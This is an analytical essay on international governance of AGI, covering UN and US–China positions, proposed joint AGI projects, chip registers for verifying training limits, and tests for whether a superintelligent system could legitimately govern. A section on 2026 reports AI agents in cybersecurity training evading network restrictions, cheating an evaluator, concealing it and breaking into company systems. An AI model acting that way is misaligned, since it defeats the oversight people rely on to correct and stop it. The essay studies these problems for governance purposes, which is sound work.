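The United States has become much more hostile to UN oversight of AI since 2024, when it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later President Donald Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". The Associated Press reported that month that he had signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and committees of company directors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it gives the UN no role.

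China generally says it wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. In 2024 it sponsored a second General Assembly resolution, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Such a body could give poorer countries access to technology they cannot afford, but it could also make them dependent on Chinese systems and standards, much as American companies would like them to depend on American ones. China could support UN talks and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

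The two powers have also started to deal with each other directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Axios reported that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and companies in these two countries build most frontier models. But a bilateral deal would give no vote to the rest of the world, including nearly every country with a serious malaria problem.

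European governments disagree more about the method than the aim. Germany and the European Commission signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, but Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign at its launch. President Emmanuel Macron of France has promoted his own Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 national leaders and 11 leaders of AI companies have signed. He wants companies to accept its principles before they get access to markets. The European Union already has a tool of this kind in its AI Act, under which the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. That is more power over AI companies than any UN body now exercises.

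Smaller states often have no say in AI rules made elsewhere. The advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Mottley wants more immediate control, and said in Bridgetown that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. This would protect Barbados from a system it uses itself, but it would not stop an attack launched from abroad. Barbados has little bargaining power alone, so sellers would be more likely to accept the condition if dozens of countries insisted on it together.

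### The price of including everyone

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body that represents the whole world. This is the UN's main advantage over William MacAskill's plan for an AGI project founded by nine rich countries. Governments that helped to write the rules for a malaria programme are more likely to share health data with it and let its staff into their villages. A body of like-minded democracies would also exclude a large share of humanity. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which measures democracy, estimated in 2025 that 72 per cent of people lived under autocratic governments.

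Universal membership has a drawback, because every government can try to shape the rules to suit itself. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024, began as a Russian proposal. Human rights groups objected to it because it requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, and some governments treat criticism of their leaders as a serious crime. The convention's defenders reply that a state may refuse a request if it has good grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions, but this protects people only if the government that receives the request is willing to refuse it.

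An AGI could make concessions to member governments more harmful. A government at war with a rebel province might agree to join the malaria programme only if the system left that province out of its figures. If the other states accepted, the AGI would send no drugs there and might still report success. If they refused, the government could keep the whole country out of the programme, and mosquitoes would keep carrying the disease across its borders. Giving an international body access to users' conversations would be even more dangerous, because a repressive member state could use them to find its critics.

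Governments that disagree about free speech may still want to hear quickly when an AI agent escapes from its developer, because the agent could attack any of them. A UN body could collect reports of such escapes without seeing ordinary users' messages. It could also publish its tests and let any member rerun them, so that no government would have to trust an inspector from a rival state. Concessions would be much harder to avoid if members shared control of an AGI's objective, because they would be bargaining over what the system does for, and to, their own citizens.

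## A new international body to build or own AGI

A UN agency could afford to inspect AI systems but not to build one. States that wanted to own an AGI together would need a new organisation with its own money, data centres and voting rules. States have tried to share powerful or expensive technologies before, with mixed results.

### Earlier attempts at shared ownership

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to producing bomb material. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, attributes the serious hearing the plan got to the sense of crisis the atomic bomb had created. In calmer times, governments would probably have dismissed it as naive.

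Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority's controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its programme and admit inspectors while the Americans were still armed. It rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and tested a bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, because by then both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. A joint AGI project that asked China to stop training models while an American-led group continued would invite the same objection the Soviet Union made to Baruch's plan.

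CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has been far more successful. Eleven countries set it up in 1952 for research "of a purely fundamental nature", according to TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, and it now has 25 member states. Each has one vote in CERN's council and pays according to its national income. The founding convention forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Members can accept these rules because discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no direct commercial or military use. If an AGI project published everything about its system, thieves and rivals could copy it.

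AGI would also cost more than CERN's planned new collider. Swissinfo's *CERN’s next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe* puts the collider's price at $19 billion, which CERN still has to raise. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about twice as much.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had to make money as well as share a technology. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology and could have built the network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US chose to work with partners to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

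Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the network. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever.

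Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, because the United States had promised to renegotiate. A state that already controlled an AGI would be under less pressure to keep such a promise. The Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival AGI project could cause a serious accident even if it stayed small.

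The fourth precedent is a warning for poor countries. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Enterprise, an international company that would mine the deep seabed for all humanity. Private mining companies had to survey two sites of equal value, and the International Seabed Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Companies also had to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms, and member states had to finance its first mine. Rich countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed the technology and financing requirements. The reserved sites remained, but by 2025 the Enterprise had still not mined anything. A country with a legal claim to AGI's benefits, but without money or compute, could likewise be unable to use its claim.

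### Designs for a joint AGI project

People use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts and finds no consistent view of what such a body should do. The European Commission uses the name for a plan to build huge data centres, mainly for EU countries. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that a spokeswoman called the reference to CERN symbolic. Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might not be able to take part.

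*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much stricter version, in which MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work at one highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore, on computers cut off from the internet. It would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would stop if it could not.

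MAGIC's members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). OpenAI used about 20 times as much to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the ban would now cover many ordinary commercial models. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule and do not discuss whether states would agree to the proposal. Other treaty drafts are stricter. One, reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would cap the laboratory's own models at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

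In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining four institutions. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, and an international agency would check that they did so. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and leading companies would also build frontier AI together, much as allies share the cost of the American F-35 fighter. Allies could object or leave, but the US government would probably make the decisions, and the data centres would be in the United States. The first three institutions could work without the fourth, so governments could set them up before agreeing on joint ownership.

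A company could also own the AGI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests one or more companies that sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Only citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI could buy shares with extra votes. The host government would regulate the company and promise not to seize it. Bostrom argues that this is close to the present situation, so it could start quickly and with private money.

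He also doubts that a CERN for AI could move as fast as a company, or keep secrets if it hired staff from all over the world. These are good reasons to prefer his plan if AGI is only a few years away. But shareholders usually want profit, and most people with malaria own no shares, so the project might neglect their needs.

| Design | Members | Votes | Compute and weights | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
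| CERN for AI | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Usually shared data centres | Mostly members' researchers |
| MAGIC | All states that sign | No rule proposed | One secure site | Members, equally |
| MacAskill's plan | Nine founders, and others that buy in | By equity | Half the compute in the US, half with other founders; weights divided among founders | Investors, and countries that follow the rules |
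| Belfield's plan | US, allies and companies | US probably decides | Data centres in the US | US first, then its partners |
| Bostrom's plan | Shareholders anywhere | By type of share | The company's, ideally in several countries | Shareholders and countries that tax them |

### The votes in MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's plan, modelled on Intelsat, is far more detailed than the others. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. It could then slow down at dangerous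 moments without losing its lead.

He warns that by the end of the decade the largest training run might cost $1 trillion. If investors paid for a $1 trillion project in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $580 billion and the other eight founders about $21 billion each on average. For New Zealand, that average share would be about 8% of its annual GDP of roughly $260 billion.

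The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission, would share 10 per cent for free. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Votes would follow equity, except that companies and individuals would get none.

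Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include what values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

Suppose that countries buy the whole 23 per cent and countries in good standing can vote. The founders together would have 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, and everyone else's 33 per cent would be just too little to block them. The United States would need almost 15 percentage points from other countries to pass a major decision.

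If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the other votes are rescaled to add up to 100, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and reaches two-thirds alone. The same would be true at the start, before the project had sold any of these shares. The plan leaves unclear whether countries in good standing would get votes as well as income. If they got only income, the American share of the votes would rise to 77.6 per cent.

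| Who can vote | United States (%) | Nine founders (%) | Other countries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if countries buy the 23% | 52.0 | 67.0 | 33.0 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5 | 87.0 | 13.0 |
| Founders only | 77.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

If companies buy all of the 23 per cent of equity on sale, the main check on the United States is the rule that six founders must agree, which means it needs five partners. This rule is in the main text of Forethought's plan but not in the attached draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes and so might let the United States choose the AI's values alone. Buying a few more votes would not help the smaller founders much. If countries bought 1.5 points of the equity and companies bought the rest, the United States would fall just below two-thirds, but could reach it with the support of one small ally.

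Encrypted weights and kill switches would be further checks on the United States. At least six founders would have to cooperate to unlock the weights, if engineers can make this work. But chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the data centre might find a way to copy the decrypted weights. If each founder could use the kill switches alone, one government could halt a malaria programme to win a trade dispute.

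Bostrom suggests a version that is harder to abuse. Data centres would keep running only while enough countries regularly sent a signed electronic message. If there were nine countries and at least four had to send the message, six would have to withhold it to stop the data centres.

### What other countries would receive

MacAskill would offer countries in good standing restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These countries would also receive 10 per cent of the equity, half of it split equally between them and half according to population.

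If 190 countries qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Nigeria would get about $1.7 billion, or $7 per person, and Malta about $270 million, or almost $500 per person. An equal payment to every country is generous to small ones, which may help win their support, but it is a poor way to reach people who need money.

Nearly ending extreme poverty might cost roughly $500 billion a year. The whole 10 per cent would match that only if the project made $5 trillion a year, and even then much of the money would go to countries with few poor people. The founders, with about 9 per cent of the world's population, would own 67 per cent of the equity. MacAskill's plan would therefore give poor countries a useful income if AGI became extremely profitable, but it is not a plan to end poverty.

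Bostrom defends his own plan using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. By this measure, wide share ownership is slightly more equal than an American national project, but it leaves out anyone with no savings. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for them, though a poor country's government would have to find the money.

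MAGIC's discoveries might be easier to share than its profits, because a drug design costs almost nothing to copy. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC check such discoveries for danger and then distribute them to all members. Members would still have to make and deliver the drugs.

### What the project would need to fight malaria

A project that aims to benefit humanity could still use all its compute for profitable work, so it would need an explicit mandate for public goods. MacAskill's draft treaty describes beneficial AGI as helping people live longer and happier lives. But its list of major decisions doesn't include how to divide compute between research and business, so the United States could probably decide this alone. MAGIC comes closer to such a mandate because it would begin with systems for scientific tasks such as curing cancer, but it makes no similar commitment on poverty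 or climate change.

Reserving a share of compute for public-good research would make such a mandate harder to ignore. If the project ran 10 gigawatts of data centres and reserved 5 per cent, researchers would have half a gigawatt, worth about $20 billion. A rule like the Seabed Authority's could stop the project from reserving only its oldest machines. The project would divide its machines into blocks of supposedly equal value, and the public-good researchers would choose theirs first.

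None of the five designs has a reserve like this, though Hausenloy and colleagues mention a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely. The idea has some political support. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to expand researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

The project would need patent rules before it invents anything. Under MacAskill's plan, it would own its inventions, and giving the rights to a company would be a major decision. Members could agree in advance to license every new malaria drug through the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body that arranges for generic manufacturers to make patented medicines for poorer countries. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as a precedent for access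 to medicines. This is a weak example because the agreement required more countries to grant drug patents, and access came largely from its exceptions and later political pressure.

Even if a drug is licensed for free, someone still has to get it to village clinics. A country would need nurses, lorries and electricity to get much use from AGI's discoveries, just as it needed a ground station to use Intelsat's satellites. Health ministries, Gavi and the Global Fund already do much of this work, so the project should probably pay them instead of creating its own delivery service. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, just over 1 per cent of one year's profit would match everything donors pledged to the Global Fund in 2025 for a three-year period.

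Tackling climate change needs a different kind of payment, because a cement works may refuse a clean process that it can license for free if ordinary cement is still cheaper. Members would have to pay the difference or charge for carbon. None of the designs includes a fund for this or names delivery partners. MacAskill's profit shares could provide some of the money, but the governments that received them could spend them on anything.

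### Checking that nobody trains an AGI elsewhere

A monopoly would not last long if a member could train a rival system in secret. Compute is the easiest thing to check. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

He proposes that manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique number, which an international register would record. Inspectors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were there. They could also send randomly chosen chips coded questions that only an idle chip could answer in time. This would reveal whether a chip was busy without showing what it was computing.

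Inspectors could also check roughly where future chips are. Their computer would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so an answer within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because the network may be congested. Other chips might be designed to block a large training run until several countries had approved it electronically. Engineers would have to build these features into new chips, and the millions already in use would lack them.

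Inspectors could detect violations much more easily under a high training limit than a low one. MacAskill would require permission for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. An Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A 100-day run at MacAskill's limit would take about 290,000 of these chips and some 400 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. A run of the same length at MAGIC's limit would take about 290 chips, which would fit in a large room.

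Suppose the register contains 10 million chips. If a state secretly moved 290,000 of them, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it moved only 290, they would have to check about 100,000 for the same chance. A low limit forbids more of the dangerous training runs but is much harder to enforce.

Better algorithms make secret training runs harder to find because the runs need fewer chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, about 9,000 chips could do the work of 290,000 after five years. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the compute limit over time, but inspectors would then have to find smaller runs, which are easier to hide. Inspectors would also miss smuggled chips and chips that a factory never reported. China makes its own AI chips, so a reliable register would need its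 cooperation.

Finding a secret project may not be enough to stop it. MacAskill proposes cutting violators off from all AI-related trade. That would hurt a country that relied on imported AI, but a government that expected to finish its own AGI within a month might accept the loss.

### Why the United States and China might stay out

MacAskill thinks the United States could gain money, talent and a more secure supply of chips from a joint project, while still making most of the decisions. Its partners also have some leverage, since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But this leverage is limited. Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk losing American protection against China by joining other allies in a rival project without the United States.

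MacAskill expects American leaders to be more willing to support a joint project if they believe AI could soon improve itself extremely fast. But he thinks they are more likely to see AI as no bigger a change than electricity or the internet, which would make them harder to persuade. The proposal is also unfinished, and the researchers do not currently plan to continue working on it, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

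The present American government would probably refuse. In November President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But his government cooperates with partners it has chosen. That month it signed a declaration with nine countries to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and attack, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed, but MacAskill's other four partners, including the Netherlands, did not. Sharing security measures is also much easier than giving allies a vote on American AI.

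China poses a problem for MacAskill's plan similar to the one Baruch's plan faced. China could buy equity, but even with the whole 23 per cent it could not block a decision that all nine founders supported. If it stayed out and kept training frontier models, it would lose access to AI-related trade. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said in November that her government opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. China also has a better alternative to joining than the Soviet Union had with satellites. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

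Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of spying would be too high. Bostrom thinks rivals might eventually rely on a shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing could lead to catastrophe. There are signs of such concern. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival three days before Trump met Xi in November. After the meeting, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but neither government published many details.

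The two countries might find it easier to limit each other's training runs than to own an AGI together. They could let inspectors count chips without showing them how their best models work, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without sharing the designs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up. Either approach could make AI development safer without the trust that joint ownership requires, but neither would give a malaria programme its own AGI.

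## Legitimate supervision of a system more capable than its supervisors

If states obtained an AGI for the malaria programme, and it was better than any ministry at choosing which districts should get a scarce vaccine first, ministries would have good reason to consult it. Whether they would also have a duty to obey it depends on what gives anyone the right to decide for others. Philosophers have proposed several answers, mostly with human experts in mind.

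### Skill and the right to decide

A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that does not entitle her to give him orders. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that whoever knows best should be in charge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. They could reasonably reject rule by any particular group of experts, for instance because its members may share an unnoticed bias. A government could likewise accept that an AGI's vaccine plans had been excellent and still suspect it of favouring the countries that trained it.

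Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, allowed experts more authority. He held that an authority is legitimate if people who obey it do better at what they already have reason to do than they would by using their own judgement. A health minister already has reason to save as many children as she can. If her own plan would save 900 and the AGI's would save 1,100, she should follow the AGI's, even if she cannot work out how the AGI reached it. But this authority covers only the questions on which the system does better. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a country's health priorities might be one of them.

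Philip Pettit's objection applies even when the minister is right to obey. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a ruler dominates people if he could interfere in their lives at will, whether or not he ever does. Suppose the AGI gives a village its fair share of vaccine every year, but could stop tomorrow and no one could prevent it. The villagers then depend on its goodwill, much as a slave depends on a kind master's. A good record could satisfy Raz, but Pettit would also want the villagers to have an effective way to challenge the system.

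In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher applied these worries to "algocracy", or government by algorithm. He feared that decisions could get better while the public lost the ability to understand or take part in them. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of some decisions, or adapt by having humans review the results, but he doubted that either would fully solve the problem.

International bodies can't meet the standards of a democratic state, because the world has no common electorate. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed more modest standards in 2006. Under these, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution, and it should respect basic human rights, provide benefits that people could not get without it and do what it claims to do. It should also publish enough for outsiders to check its work and challenge the terms on which it is held accountable. An AGI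 programme might easily meet the standard for benefits and still fail the one for outside checking. The consent requirement is also awkward, because a dictator's consent is little evidence of what his people want, and a democracy may be too poor to refuse.

### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, combines ideas like these into six tests of whether an artificial system should govern. A system passes only if:

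- people can accept the reasons for its power (legitimacy);
- it has to explain itself and faces consequences for failure (accountability);
- people can correct it or shut it down (corrigibility);
- people can effectively contest its decisions (non-domination);
- it handles only what lower levels of government cannot (subsidiarity);
- the rest of government can carry on if it fails (resilience).

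Rost applies the tests to an imaginary superintelligence with authority over one field, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep control of everything else, can override or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it periodically. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds would remain even if engineers had largely solved alignment.

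| Test | Institution today | Superintelligent authority | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk score but not rely on it alone | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks publish minutes and answer to legislators | Overseers cannot judge its explanations | May improve with technology |
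| Corrigibility | Roman dictators served for at most six months | It must accept limits it could overcome | May improve with technology |
| Non-domination | Governments, parliament and courts check the European Commission | None of these can contest it effectively | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments can object to EU bills | It outperforms lower levels at almost everything | Fails; design might repair it |
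| Resilience | Regulators added extra layers after the 2008 financial crisis | One failure can spread everywhere | Fails; design might repair it |

Legislators can supervise a central bank even though its economists know far more about money than most of them do. They can see that inflation is 9 per cent when the target is 2, and a committee can question the bank's governor with help from its own economists. The government can eventually appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, legislators might see a bad result without being able to tell what caused it. They could ask for an explanation but not assess the answer, and there would be no governor to replace.

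These checks work partly because they are independent. A central bank that publishes uninformative minutes, for example, may still face a tough hearing. Suppose three checks each miss one bad decision in ten. If they fail independently, only one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all fail whenever the same overseers cannot evaluate a decision, one in ten gets through. Rost thinks legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would likewise fail together if people could not judge the system at all, because people have to understand its reasons to accept them, evaluate its performance to hold it to account, and recognise an arbitrary decision to contest it.

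Subsidiarity fails because the system's success gives people reasons to extend its powers. Parliaments that liked its vaccine plans might vote to let it run hospital budgets too. In an epidemic it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it saved lives. The limits of its field may also be unclear, since vaccination depends on roads and electricity. Rost suggests a remedy for each danger: limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and independent reviewers who decide where the mandate ends. Several systems that checked one another could be more resilient, but this would mean giving up a single authority.

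The European Union's experience suggests that such limits need to be binding. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object that a draft law intrudes on national matters, the Commission has to review it. Twelve parliaments forced such a review in 2012, over a bill on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the bill, but said it did so because governments would not support it. The rules would have allowed the Commission to continue despite the parliaments' objections.

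In Rost's view, better institutions cannot fix the other two failures. Political theory does not explain what would justify a decision that nobody affected by it can understand, or what it would mean to contest the decisions of a system that argues, predicts and plans better than all its critics.

Rost defines the system as beyond human understanding, so an obvious objection is that it was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that they separate failures people could repair from those they could not. This is a fair defence of the tests, but the verdict on legitimacy still depends heavily on the definition. Rost thinks a system limited to reasons people can follow would lose its advantage, but finding an answer is often much harder than understanding the reasons for it. An AGI might compare millions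 of vaccine plans before recommending that one district get its doses in May, and the reason could simply be that the road floods in June. A system limited in this way would probably keep most of its advantage in dividing vaccines, because it could still search and calculate far beyond human ability before explaining what it found.

### Checking experts by their results

People already supervise experts whose work they could not do. A beginner can tell from the score that a chess program has beaten the world champion. Around 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. The state's adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. Death rates were falling elsewhere too, and later research found that some surgeons had started avoiding the sickest patients. Even so, patients and officials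 without surgical training could see which hospitals were doing badly.

Results are much less useful for judging an expert when that expert reports them. Investors trusted the financier Bernard Madoff for decades because his returns were steady, but he had made up the figures on their statements. They could have caught him without matching his knowledge of finance if someone independent had checked whether the shares existed.

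Supervisors don't have to be as capable as the system if results come quickly, other people measure them and there is something to compare them with. Rost doubts that these conditions would hold, because a superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody would know what would have happened without it, and could shape the measures by which people judged it. Random assignment would deal with much of the first problem. A malaria programme could pick half of its districts at random to follow the AGI's plan, while the rest followed the ministry's. If deaths were independent of each other, chance alone would almost never produce a gap as large as 1,000 children dying under the ministry's plan and 800 under the AGI's. But malaria deaths cluster in outbreaks, so a real trial would need more districts than it would if they were independent. Surprise surveys by people who do not report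 to the system would make the figures harder to manipulate.

None of this would help much with solar geoengineering, because there is no second planet to use as a control and some effects would take decades to appear. Rare disasters are also difficult to rule out by counting successes. If a system makes 300 decisions without a serious error, its supervisors can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, provided later decisions resemble the earlier ones. A 1 per cent chance of error is much too high for a decision that could kill a million people. The claim that supervisors must match a system's ability is too strong for vaccines but much more persuasive for the climate.

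### Where supervision fell short in 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, which was about these events. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI could do. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

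According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief identifies failures "in several layers at once", in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. This resembles Rost's warning about checks that weaken together, but the agents did not have to be far cleverer than their supervisors. OpenAI had built the agents, owned many of the machines and could stop the tests without any government's permission. An international supervisor would lack these advantages and would first have had to learn of the problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

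Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a company's negligence as unexplained behavior by its model. In their view, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want courts to hold companies liable, which would not require settling whether AI might escape human control. The brief does discuss liability, but notes that it is difficult to prove what caused the harm, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

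The two readings are more compatible than Tucker and colleagues suggest, because a careless company can also train a model that pursues the wrong goal. If they are right about the main cause, that is encouraging, because supervisors can fine a model's owner for poor security without being as intelligent as the model. But liability may offer little protection if an international body runs the system. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has legal immunity, and the UN raised only a small part of the $400 million it sought to fight the disease and help those affected. States that put an AGI in charge of vaccines would have to agree in advance that the people it harmed could sue.

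The panel does not recommend a particular institution, but it reviews methods from other dangerous industries, including aviation's system of reporting and investigating accidents. However, the Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* reports that countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules, usually because they lack skilled investigators and sometimes because the findings are sensitive. A body that investigates AI accidents would need its own staff and the right to publish without the consent of the company or government involved.

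It would also have to work faster than the UN does now. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in July that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The Global Dialogue, to which the panel reports, will next meet in May 2027 (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026), ten months after the attack on Hugging Face.

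### A ladder of authority

Institutions could expand a system's authority in steps as their trust in it grew, and could also withdraw that authority. Suppose five countries share a supply of a new malaria vaccine that covers 10 million children, but 40 million children need it.

At the lowest step, the AGI gives **advice**. It publishes a ranking of districts with its reasons, which each ministry is free to ignore. This step requires modest evidence. The programme could give the system only the data available in past years and compare its plans with what ministries actually did. Appeals are simple because a nurse who knows that her clinic's fridge is broken can tell the ministry, which can change the plan. Ministries can go back by no longer using the advice, but they need to keep planners who can work without it.

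On the next step, the AGI makes **recommendations that a committee must ratify** before they take effect. The programme should first run the lottery trial and test the committee as well as the system. Officials could mix 20 deliberately faulty plans in with the real ones. If the committee caught only six, its approval would be weak evidence that a plan was sound. Districts should see each plan and be able to demand a hearing before the vote. If the committee rejects the plan, the ministry's own plan takes effect.

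Hearing from the people affected by a decision can reveal errors that supervisors miss. In December 2020, Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm, a simple set of rules, to allocate its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident doctors, many of whom treated Covid patients, were on the list, and officials did not catch the problem in time. The doctors could see that the outcome was wrong without understanding the formula. They protested, and the hospital apologised and changed its plan.

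With **limited delegated decisions**, the AGI acts without approval inside fixed bounds. For example, it might move up to 2 per cent of a country's vaccine doses between districts each month when a fridge fails or an outbreak starts. It should first have made several hundred such decisions under human review without a serious error. Appeals have to be fast because vaccines expire. A human tribunal could rule within a week, and the programme could hold back 500,000 doses for districts that win their appeals.

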